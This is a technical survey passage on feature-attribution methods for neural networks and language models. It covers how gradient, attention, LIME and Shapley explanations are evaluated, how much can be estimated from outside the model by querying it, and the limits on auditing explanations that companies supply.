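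Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this, because $g$ cancels. In the example, "cat" minus "dog" is $2x_1 - x_2$ both before and after the change. Tan and colleagues explained such differences in their study of language-model failures. The gap of 0.03 between the yoga page and the runner-up is also safer to explain than the yoga page's score of 9.37. If someone added to every page's score a number that depended only on the query, the order and the gap would stay the same, but the gradient of the yoga page's score with respect to the query's words would change.

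$g$ doesn't affect the gradient of the probability either. But taking gradients after the softmax doesn't fully solve the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two models can have very similar losses, which depend only on the probabilities, and still have quite different loss gradients.

The algebra shows what is possible, but in practice trained networks tend to produce gradient maps with recognisable objects in them. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that a logit also measures, on a logarithmic scale, how typical an image is of the logit's class. If so, the gradient for "cat" would show which changes make the picture more typical of cats, and these may differ from the changes that help tell a cat from a dog.

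They tested the idea by training networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra objective that aligned this implicit measure with the real images. The maps became more structured and explanatory when alignment improved, and less so when it worsened. In one setting, the objective reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%, so a network with clearer maps can be a worse classifier. They also recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit may only show that the altered image is less typical of its class.

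### What scores that add up can't tell you

Integrated gradients and SHAP are popular partly because they satisfy the completeness axiom. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this property can make the scores useless for some common questions, such as whether increasing a feature would increase the output. Their result concerns how the output of a model $f$ varies when feature $j$ stays within a distance $\delta$ of its current value $x_j$. It has four conditions:

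- **The method is complete.** For a baseline distribution $\mu$, which may be a single input, the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $\mu$.
- **The method is linear**, in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function and its own baseline values alone.
- **The baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood.** The feature can take any value in some interval around $[x_j - \delta,\; x_j + \delta]$, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling inside the larger interval but outside the smaller one.
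- **The models are rich enough.** The class of possible models must include enough functions that behave in a given way near $x$ and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to decide between two behaviours near $x$, such as rising and falling. If they ignored the scores and answered "falling" at random 30% of the time, they would be right 30% of the time for falling models and 70% of the time for rising ones, which adds up to 100%. Under the four conditions, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total across all the models in question.

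Suppose three models each take a single feature and return 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 2. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in all three models.

| Model | Integrated gradients | Gradient at 2 | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| $1.5 - \lvert x - 1.5 \rvert$ | 1 | −1 | Output falls |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | No change |

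A score of 0 can be just as misleading. The function $\lvert x - 1 \rvert$ equals 1 at both the baseline, $x = 0$, and the input, $x = 2$, so its score is 0, even though increasing $x$ from 2 increases the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how well the treatment appeared to work. Those values alone don't justify that conclusion.

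The theorem doesn't cover some questions and models. Linear models aren't rich enough to meet its last condition, and most attribution methods give correct answers for them. For an infinitesimally small change, the plain gradient gives the answer by definition, as in the table, although complete and linear methods can still fail. The theorem as stated also leaves out features with a few possible values, such as a word that is present or absent. Scores can mislead there too, since removing a feature with a score of 2/3 from the saturated function earlier changed nothing. The theorem also doesn't challenge using these scores to divide up the total difference from the baseline.

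The theorem is about the worst case, and a method that fails there could still work for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that complete and linear methods could fail on those too. It is more reliable to run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature and observe the output. This requires no access to the internals, so for a specific question about behaviour, an auditor who can only query the model may be better off than one who has only a heatmap.

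A more recent theorem concerns models that perform equally well but rely on different features. If two columns of a table carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that uses the first and another run a model that uses the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across the models, and put every pair of features in order. An auditor examining one fixed model can give up consistency across models, but should then expect the ranking to change if the developer retrains.

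### Two ways to remove text

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and four English tasks: judging the sentiment of short film reviews, doing the same for long ones, sorting news by topic, and deciding how two sentences relate (the e-SNLI dataset). For each text, they kept the top-ranked 20% of the tokens and measured how much of the prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the top-ranked tokens beat, so useless scores should get about 50%.

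They also removed the remaining text in two ways, by deleting it and by replacing it with tokens from other examples, which keeps the length normal. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" are the only words left, the score is 0.72, so 79% of the original signal remains. If random words fill the gaps, the score is 0.61 and 39% remains. The win rate for the same two words falls from 92% to 68%.

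For attention scores on Llama-3.2 and e-SNLI, the change in win rate was much larger, from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. A researcher who used only one of these methods would call the explanation either faithful or worse than random, depending on which they chose. This was an extreme case. In 23 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the attention scores stayed on the same side of the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. For Qwen on e-SNLI, the two win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%.

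Comparison with random selections also reveals misleading explanations. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. In several short reviews, the gradient for Llama-3.1 selected the word "a" rather than the adjectives and did worse than every random selection. Yet on e-SNLI the gradient for the same model had a win rate of 97.2%, the highest in the English results, so a method's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another.

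Some of the bad results may be due more to the model than to the method. With a standard prompt, GPT-2 got only 31% of the e-SNLI questions right, no better than guessing among three answers, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

In three of the models, win rates on e-SNLI barely correlated with how well the selected words matched the words people had marked as important. This supports treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties.

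A smaller experiment on BERT compares LIME with three methods that use the model's internals. The scores below measure how much of the prediction remains when the input contains only the top-ranked words.

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 0.182 | 0.450 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0.149 | 0.406 |
| Attention | 0.398 | 0.385 | 0.352 |
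| Gradient | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LIME came first on two of the three datasets and the plain gradient on the third, so access to the model's internals gave no consistent advantage. Few of these results were clearly better than random for individual texts. The best result was the gradient's on long reviews, where it passed a significance test for 57% of the texts.

### Keeping the same amount of text

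Huang and Chan found that a popular family of tests mostly rewards methods for keeping more words. These tests use a word's score as the probability of keeping it, so a method that scores all words highly keeps most of the text. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got only 0.089.

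For each method, their correction raises all the scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, keep half the words on average, while their squares, 0.64 and 0.04, keep about a third. They compared nine methods, including random scores, on Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three classification datasets and two that required longer answers.

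After the correction, every method beat random scores for sufficiency on average, for both language models. The results for comprehensiveness were much weaker. For one model, random scores got 0.499 and the other methods got between 0.490 and 0.520. The methods also beat random scores only when more than half the words stayed in the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need the surrounding context or because the methods rank the wrong words highest.

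Reading the model's internals helped with sufficiency. The usual gradient methods averaged about 0.50 on one model and 0.46 on the other, compared with 0.46 and 0.42 for ReAGent, a model-agnostic method. However, Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to few queries to save computation, so it might have done better with more.

### Gradients and attention on Llama-3.1-8B

Jantsch and colleagues found that integrated gradients did far better than other gradient methods on questions about a paragraph, and their comparison also included attention. Their combined measure is the result after keeping only the top-ranked tokens minus the result after blanking them out, so higher is better.

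| Method | Completing a fact | Questions about a paragraph | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |

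Averaged attention weights beat integrated gradients on all three tasks, which is surprising after the 2019 experiments on attention. But those experiments mostly used recurrent networks, and this one tests only whether the top-ranked tokens affect the output. Attention rollout did worse than the simple average on all three tasks, and worse than random on fact completion.

Jantsch and colleagues designed the comparison to test their own method, which had the best combined score on every task. They acknowledge that blanking out tokens may create unfamiliar inputs. Methods are hard to tell apart on the film reviews because sentiment is spread over many words. With random rankings, the measure was 84.4 after removing the top tokens and 85.9 after keeping only those tokens, so it hardly mattered which words the model saw.

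Jantsch and colleagues found that the plain gradient did slightly worse than random on these reviews, both when its top tokens were removed and when only those remained. Huang and Chan used the same model and dataset but found that the gradient beat random scores for sufficiency. Both studies blanked out words by setting their embeddings to zero. However, Jantsch and colleagues kept a fixed number of top-ranked tokens and measured the probability of the correct answer, while Huang and Chan kept words at random, with probabilities based on their scores, and measured the change in all the output probabilities.

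## What can be recovered from outside the model

An auditor who can only send queries can compute some attribution scores and approximate others. With enough queries, the auditor can approximate integrated gradients, because these scores depend only on how the model maps inputs to outputs. The auditor can't approximate attention weights this way, because two models can give the same output for every input but have different attention weights.

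### What each method reads

| Method | What it reads | Can queries replace the internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad | How fast the output changes near the input | Approximately |
| Integrated gradients | The same, at many points between baseline and input | Approximately, with more queries |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at one internal layer | No |
| LRP, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation | Weights and activations at every layer | No, with one exception |
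| Attention weights, attention rollout | Attention weights in one or more layers | No |
| Attention weights times gradients | Attention weights and their gradients | No |
| Feature removal, LIME, Shapley values | Outputs for altered inputs | They need no internals |

The exception is the basic LRP rule on a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, where it gives the same scores as gradient times input.

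Suppose two simplified attention layers each receive two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first gives both positions a weight of 0.5 and uses the values $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, so its output is $x_1 + x_2$. The second gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and uses the values $1.25x_1$ and $5x_2$, so its output is also $x_1 + x_2$. An auditor who sent every possible input to both layers would get identical outputs. The gradient is (1, 1) for both, but an attention heatmap would show equal weights for the first layer and 80% on $x_1$ for the second.

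LRP's other rules have the same problem, as we saw earlier with the positive-only rule. These scores reflect how the network is built, and its outputs don't contain that information.

An auditor doesn't need access to a model's internals to learn what would change a decision, since models with identical outputs respond to every change in the input in the same way. The auditor does need that access to learn which part of the network produced the decision.

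### The price of a gradient

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to raise one feature slightly, run the model again and divide the change in output by the size of the step:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the step, and $e_i$ means that only feature $i$ changes. This estimate is called a forward difference. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 2$, a step of 0.001 gives 4.001, while the true gradient is 4. *MAFT* (2024) uses forward differences to test neural networks for unfair decisions without access to their internals, and notes that the error is proportional to the step.

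Estimating a gradient by querying the model takes one query for the original input and one for each feature. For a loan model with 20 columns, that is 21 queries, or 1,050 for integrated gradients with 50 points. An outside auditor could easily make that many queries.

Images require far more queries. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 150,529 queries, and gradients at 50 points take about 7.5 million. At 100 queries per second, explaining one image would take almost 21 hours. With access to the model's internals, the same explanation takes 50 backward passes.

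The auditor also needs precise numbers. Suppose an interface rounds its outputs to four decimal places, so each one can be off by 0.00005. The difference between two outputs can then be off by 0.0001, and dividing by a step of 0.001 turns this into an error of 0.1. A larger step reduces the rounding error but makes the estimate less local. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give bounds on the total error, which for one feature come to

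$$\frac{Lh}{2} + \frac{2\epsilon}{h}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in an output and $L$ limits how fast the gradient itself can change. The best step is $2\sqrt{\epsilon / L}$. For $x^2$, $L$ is 2, so the best step is 0.01 and the error can be as large as 0.02. A gradient smaller than that could be lost entirely, and in an image most of them may be very small.

Forward differences are useless if the interface returns only a label. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the label, so the estimate is almost always 0. Probabilities are enough for many purposes, but they give only the differences between logits.

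### Random directions

Another approach changes all the features at once. The auditor draws a random direction, moves the input a small step that way, measures the rate of change and multiplies it by the direction. The average over many directions approximates the gradient:

$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{f(x + h u_k) - f(x)}{h}\, u_k$$

Take $f = 3x_1 - x_2$, whose gradient is (3, −1). Along the direction (1, 1), the output rises at a rate of 2, and multiplying the direction by that rate gives an estimate of (2, 2). Along (1, −1), the rate is 4, which gives (4, −4). Both estimates are far from the gradient, but their average is exactly (3, −1). If both randomly chosen directions had been (1, 1), the average would have been (2, 2).

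The number of queries no longer depends on the number of features, so an auditor can stop after 5,000 and have an estimate of all 150,528 gradient values. The estimate will be noisy. For a model that is nearly linear around the input, with precise outputs and normally distributed directions, the variance formula in Berahas and colleagues implies a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1}{N}}$$

times the length of the true gradient, where $n$ is the number of features and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For 5,000 directions, the error is about 5.5 times as long as the gradient. For 150,529 directions, it is as long as the gradient, although forward differences would have been nearly exact for the same number of queries. Reducing it to 10% would take 15 million directions.

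Berahas and colleagues conclude that matching the accuracy of forward differences takes at least about as many random directions as there are features. They see no advantage in using random directions for standard optimisation. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) also finds that random directions give less accurate gradients for the same number of samples.

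Attribution can tolerate more error than optimisation if a few features dominate. With 5,000 directions, the error on each value is about 1.4% of the gradient's length. A typical value is only 0.26% of that length, so the error hides most of the map, but a value as large as 10% would stand out clearly.

An auditor can also group the pixels. If the image is divided into a 14 × 14 grid and each square is changed as a unit, forward differences need only 197 queries, but the map can't separate an object's outline from the background in the same square. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) reports a large variance in its estimates from randomly altered queries, and reduces it by working on the image block by block.

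### Gradient-like maps from 5,000 queries

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) applies random directions to integrated gradients. For each query, its method, GEEX, picks a random point on the line from the baseline to the image and adds random noise to it. GEEX weights the noise by the model's output, averages over all the queries and multiplies the result by each pixel's change from the baseline. This combines information from neighbouring points on the line, whereas estimating the gradient separately at 50 points would divide the queries among those points and leave a noisy estimate at each.

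GEEX was allowed 5,000 queries per image and compared with methods that do and don't use the model's internals. The test replaced pixels with the baseline in ranked order and measured the average fractional drop in the model's confidence.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |
| SmoothGrad (reads internals) | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 |
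| Integrated gradients (reads internals) | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| Estimated gradient alone | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |

RISE covers random parts of the image with soft-edged masks and scores each pixel by the model's output when that pixel is visible.

On 784-pixel greyscale images of digits and clothing, GEEX slightly outperformed integrated gradients. On photographs, with 268,203 values each, it fell behind integrated gradients but still beat the other query-only methods, and more queries narrowed the gap. The gap on photographs also shrank when the researchers replaced removed pixels with random values instead, with GEEX scoring 0.906 and integrated gradients 0.916. But removing pixels in random order scored 0.743 in that version of the test, which left a smaller range in which the methods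 could differ.

For the photographs, Cai and Wunder also blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together. This makes patterns easier to detect but violates the assumption that each pixel's noise is independent. They describe this as a trade-off between useful and correct explanations.

The noise also has an effect that more queries can't remove. Averaging over noisy copies gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, which SmoothGrad also estimates. At the input (2, 1), the saturated function from earlier has a gradient of 0. If the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 1, as it did for the greyscale images, about 8% of the noisy copies fall where the gradient is 1, so the estimate converges to about 0.08. Cai and Wunder offer a proof that GEEX converges to integrated gradients, but this example shows that the limit can differ from integrated gradients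 when the noise is wide and the model's gradient changes abruptly.

### When the model accepts only text

None of this works on a typical hosted language model, because the interface accepts only whole tokens, not embeddings. Most points on the line that integrated gradients follows don't correspond to any text.

The interface may also return only text, not probabilities. The auditor can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but this is slow. If the true probability is 0.5, 1,000 answers give an estimate accurate to within about 3 percentage points. That is enough to detect the effect of removing an important sentence, but not the effect of a tiny change. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would take about a million answers.

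Changing the prompt can also change the whole answer, so the old and new answers can't be compared token by token. Randl and colleagues avoid this by generating one answer from all the retrieved documents and holding it fixed. For each altered set of documents, they record the probability the model gives to each token of that answer, given the tokens before it. An outsider can do the same only if the interface lets the user supply part of the answer and returns the probabilities of tokens the user specifies.

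What remains is to alter whole words, sentences or documents and observe larger changes in the output.

### Removing one feature at a time

Feature removal measures how much the output falls when one feature is removed and everything else stays the same. A prompt of 15 sentences takes 16 queries, one for the full prompt and 15 that each leave out a different sentence. Removal is the most direct of the substitutes and the easiest to explain to someone affected by a decision.

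Removing words from the input can also reveal differences between models. Anand and colleagues describe how Qiao and colleagues removed words from documents given to two rankers. The important words for the BERT ranker often appeared in the query or were close to it in meaning. The most important words for an older neural ranker, which matches short phrases loosely, had little obvious connection to the query.

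Removing features one at a time can mislead when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a ranker adds one point if a page contains "yoga" or "chair", and the page contains both. Removing either word changes nothing, so both score 0, even though the point depends on having at least one of them. If the ranker instead adds the point only when both words appear, removing either one loses the whole point, so both score 1 and the scores add up to 2. An auditor can detect either case by also removing the two words together, but testing every pair takes many more runs. If the auditor removes sentences instead of words, a page with 15 sentences already has 105 pairs to test.

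### LIME

LIME alters several features at once, following these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words, sentences or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Send the copies to the model and record its outputs.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

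A coefficient estimates the average effect of a part's presence across the altered copies. The ranker that needs only one of the two words outputs 1 for the copies with both words, "yoga" alone, or "chair" alone, and 0 for the copy with neither. If all four copies count equally, LIME gives each word a score of 0.5. If the fit ignores the copy with neither word, both scores are 0, as they are with removal. The weights in the fourth step can therefore determine whether a word appears to matter.

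The linear model may also fit badly. With equal weights, its prediction is off by 0.25 for each of the four copies, so LIME's scores should be reported with a measure of fit. The altered copies may be unlike normal text, which is also a problem for deletion tests.

LIME's explanation also depends on how the input is divided into parts. For photographs, LIME usually groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches. Cai and Wunder point out that the patches' boundaries tend to follow edges in the image, and vision networks rely on edges. An edge may therefore be split between two patches, with neither getting full credit for its effect on the prediction.

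### Shapley sampling

Shapley values also average over many combinations. The program starts with no features, adds them one at a time in a random order, and records how much each addition changes the output. It repeats this for many orders and averages the changes. The first word added contributes the full point in the ranker that needs either word, and the second contributes it in the ranker that needs both, so each word's average is 0.5 in both cases.

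| Rule for awarding one point | Removing one word | LIME, equal weights | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The page needs both words | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each word earns half a point | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley values divide the point fairly, but a page's owner can't work out from them whether deleting "chair" would lose none of the point, half of it or all of it.

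Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the features. Five documents have 32 subsets, while 15 sentences have 32,768 and 20 have more than a million. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, samples the subsets instead. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs, but it weights the subsets so that using all of them would give the exact values.

Randl and colleagues sample at most ten subsets per document, which covers every subset of five documents but only 100 of the 1,024 subsets of ten documents. To use a limited sample better, they draw subsets in pairs, with each document in exactly one of the two. They then fit Kernel SHAP to several random selections from the sample and average the results. They report that this brought the scores significantly closer to the exact Shapley values without running the model any more times.

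The scores showed that the language models used documents in an almost all-or-nothing way. Relevant documents got consistently high scores, and the rest clustered near 0. The models often ignored the retriever's top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some setups with three documents, these mismatches affected more than 70% of queries.

Duplicate content can make Shapley values misleading. If four retrieved pages repeat the same news story and any one would produce the answer, each gets a quarter of the credit. A page that contributes less than the story but has no duplicate could then rank first. Retrieved documents often overlap, so Randl and colleagues leave out a step of Kernel SHAP that assumes they are independent. This makes the estimate more suitable for overlapping documents, but duplicates still share the credit.

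### Explaining a surrogate model

An auditor can also query the target model with many inputs, train an open model to reproduce its outputs, and compute gradients, LRP scores or attention weights on the open model. Baehrens and colleagues did something similar to get a gradient for their iris classifier. The explanation takes no further queries to the target, but it describes what the open model used, which may differ from what the target used.

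A surrogate can imitate the model's outputs well and still rely on different features. Suppose the search engine's ranker favours pages with a number in the title, and every such page in the auditor's data also has the word "poses" in its title. The surrogate could learn to favour "poses" and agree with the ranker on all the data. Its gradient for the page "10 Yoga Poses You Can Do in a Chair" would highlight "poses" instead of "10".

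The auditor can reduce this risk by including pages that have only one of the two features, such as a page with "poses" but no number. Even if the surrogate agreed with the target on every input, its attention weights and LRP scores could still differ from the target's, because they depend on how each model computes its answer.

A surrogate is most useful for suggesting what to test. If its gradient highlights "poses", the auditor can delete "poses" and then "10" from the title and send both versions to the real ranker. The two results are better evidence about the ranker than the surrogate's whole heatmap.

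### A surrogate for sentences

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a surrogate for language models that return only text. The surrogate estimates which sentences of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the response. It scores pairs of prompts and responses instead of generating text. The score, called energy, is low when the prompt and response fit together.

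To train the surrogate, the researchers collected the target model's responses to many prompts. The surrogate learned to give these real prompt-response pairs lower energy than two kinds of false pairs. The first kind used responses written by a person or another language model, which taught the surrogate to recognise the target's style. The second kind combined part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, which taught the surrogate how the content of prompts and responses is connected.

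A second network, the interpreter, then learned to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones have low energy with the chosen response sentence and the rest have high energy. A penalty discourages the interpreter from selecting too many. Once trained, it gives its scores without querying the target model again.

In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote short biographies from lists of facts. The researchers generated new biographies from only the selected facts and others from only the remaining facts. A separate language model scored how strongly each new text supported the original sentence. The table shows the score with the selected facts minus the score without them, so higher is better.

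| Method | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Matching words in the prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The target model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using only text | 0.131 | 0.250 |

The surrogate did clearly better than random selection, but LIME did better than the surrogate for both models. The surrogate outperformed the target models' explanations of their own answers only for Llama, although Rezaee and colleagues state this result without that restriction.

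Access to probabilities helped a little. For Llama, removing one sentence at a time and measuring the change in probability scored 0.123, while LIME with probabilities scored 0.149. The surrogate also beat some methods that use the model's internals, including a gradient method that scored 0.160 for Gemma. The comparison with attention is less fair because the researchers kept every sentence with a positive score. Attention weights are always positive, so this rule selects nearly the whole prompt.

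The surrogate did much worse on other measures. When the researchers compared how likely Llama was to write the original sentence with and without the selected facts, the surrogate scored 0.124, LIME 0.421 and simple word matching 0.725. They attribute the higher scores of LIME and word matching to wording that Llama copied from the prompt. But copying is one way a prompt influences a response, so a method meant to find influence should detect it.

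The results also depend on what the surrogate is trained to learn. In one test, the surrogate was given a response and had to choose between the sentence it followed from and a distractor on the same topic. A surrogate trained only on the target's style chose correctly 57.2% of the time, close to guessing. Training only on the connections between prompts and responses raised this to 84.2%, and combining the two raised it to 95.4%. However, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the test examples, so the test measures whether the surrogate recognises sensible connections, not whether the target used them.

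In one case, a prompt contained the fragment "fuel octane" and a question about what happens when someone puts the wrong fuel in a Nissan Versa. The response advised using regular 87-octane petrol. The surrogate gave 0.88 to the fragment and 0.12 to the question, while two language models asked to judge the same response gave 0 to the fragment and 0.70 to the question. We can't tell from these scores which attribution is right, but we could test them by removing each sentence in turn and querying the target again several times.

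Training the surrogate took 20,000 queries, while LIME used 1,000 for each prompt, so the surrogate uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. If the interface returns probabilities, removing one sentence at a time takes only 16 queries for a prompt of 15 sentences, and the surrogate would match that only after 1,250 such prompts. The surrogate is also specific to one target model and one kind of task, so an auditor would have to repeat the training to examine another model or task.

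## Explanations computed by the audited company

A developer that won't release its model can compute the attributions itself and send them to the auditor. This avoids most of the limits on what queries can recover, because the company can run integrated gradients on embeddings or save attention weights as easily as any researcher with the model. But the auditor then has to trust attributions from a company that has an interest in how they look. Researchers have shown that gradient and attention explanations can be made to look harmless while the model's predictions barely change.

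A company could also make up its explanations. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and gives a false reason. They prove that a user can't detect the lie from a single explanation given by a remote service, and they find that checking several explanations for contradictions would rarely reveal it in practice.

### Comparing explanations with decisions

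Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how much data an auditor would need to tell whether a company's explanations match its model. The auditor could be a regulator, or a group of job applicants who pool what the company told them. The auditor has a random sample of applicants, the model's decision on each one and the explanation the company gave, but can't see the model or choose the inputs.

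They treat an explanation as a simple rule and a region of inputs where the rule is supposed to hold. One example would be "the model rejects applicants with no degree and under two years' experience". A gradient also fits this form, as a linear rule that holds close to the input. For a model $f$ and an applicant $x$, with a rule $g_x$ and a region $R_x$, the test uses two quantities:

$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\big], \qquad L_\gamma = \Pr\big[L(x) \ge \gamma\big]$$

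The first, the local loss, is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. If the rule predicts rejection but the model accepted 3 of the 20 sampled applicants, the estimated local loss is 15%. The second, the explainability loss, is the share of explanations whose local loss is at or above a limit $\gamma$, such as 10%. The auditor chooses the limit and tries to estimate this share.

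To judge one explanation, the auditor needs data on other applicants in the region the explanation covers. If the region covers 1% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. If it covers one in a million, the sample almost certainly contains nobody except the person who received the explanation, so the auditor could not detect a false one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the data required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of applicants in the smallest region. With too little data, any auditing procedure will give an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations.

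Regions tend to shrink as the number of features grows. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is a third of the data with 2 features, one point in 1.6 million with 14, and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

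Real data may be easier to explain than these spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect some explanations of tables with few columns to remain auditable. They believe that each image explanation applies only to a tiny region, since a SmoothGrad map of one photograph would hardly help classify another, but they don't measure this.

Their framework leaves out Shapley values, which don't describe a region. For scores that satisfy completeness, an auditor who knows the model's outputs at the input and the baseline can check the total. But the total would stay the same if the company swapped the scores for income and postcode.

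Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people who see only a model's decisions and explanations can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. They think the only remaining option is a third-party auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or even its training data. They say this might solve the problem, but don't specify what kind of access the auditor would need. They also stress that an explanation can pass their test and still mislead in other ways.

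### When the company and the auditor want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the explanations a company supplies work poorly even when it computes them correctly. Developers debugging their own model want the explanation that best reveals the fault, whereas a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant can't use to challenge the refusal.

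The bank can get such an explanation without falsifying anything, because it chooses the method, the settings, the reference data and the model. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one prediction by one model. SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while DiCE ranked the ninth feature highest. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. A bank with two equally accurate models could therefore deploy the one whose explanations look better.

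Counterfactual explanations leave the company even more choice. A counterfactual is an altered input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with €10,000 more income. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. If one changes the applicant's income and another changes their age, the bank can choose to report only the one that changes income.

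They advise auditors to ignore the company's explanations. Auditors need to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it, and if they can send queries, they can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on a dataset they choose. With access to the source code, auditors could check whether the company ran its explanation method properly, but not whether it chose the right method.

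Much of this argument depends on the company choosing the method. An auditor could specify the method, settings and baseline before the company computes anything. For a given model, output and baseline, integrated gradients has one correct answer, even if other methods would give different ones. The company would have less discretion, but still some, because it would choose the model. The advice to rely on queries also doesn't help with attention weights or most LRP scores, because queries can't recover them.

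### What truthful explanations save

Truthful explanations can also make an audit much shorter. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether changing one feature, such as a postcode, can change a model's decision. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the decision differs in 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs to query about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one where it differs.

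For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual is enough, provided it is the closest input with a different decision. Suppose a bank approves a loan when

$$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 10$$

where $x_1$ is income, $x_2$ is savings and $x_3$ is a score for the applicant's postcode. An applicant with the values (1, 1, 1) scores 4, so the bank refuses. The closest input that it would approve is (3, 2, 2), because the shortest route to approval changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The postcode score has changed, so the auditor knows that the model uses it. If its weight were 0, the counterfactual would have left it at 1.

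Other kinds of explanation save fewer queries. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. With these explanations, Yadav and colleagues needed 11 queries on average to audit a 188-node tree, trained on census data, for its use of gender, compared with 248 using random testing. For a larger tree trained on credit data, the averages were 54 and 905. Anchors, which are boxes around an input within which the decision stays the same, save no queries in the worst case, but typical anchors more than halved the number in an experiment on the census data.

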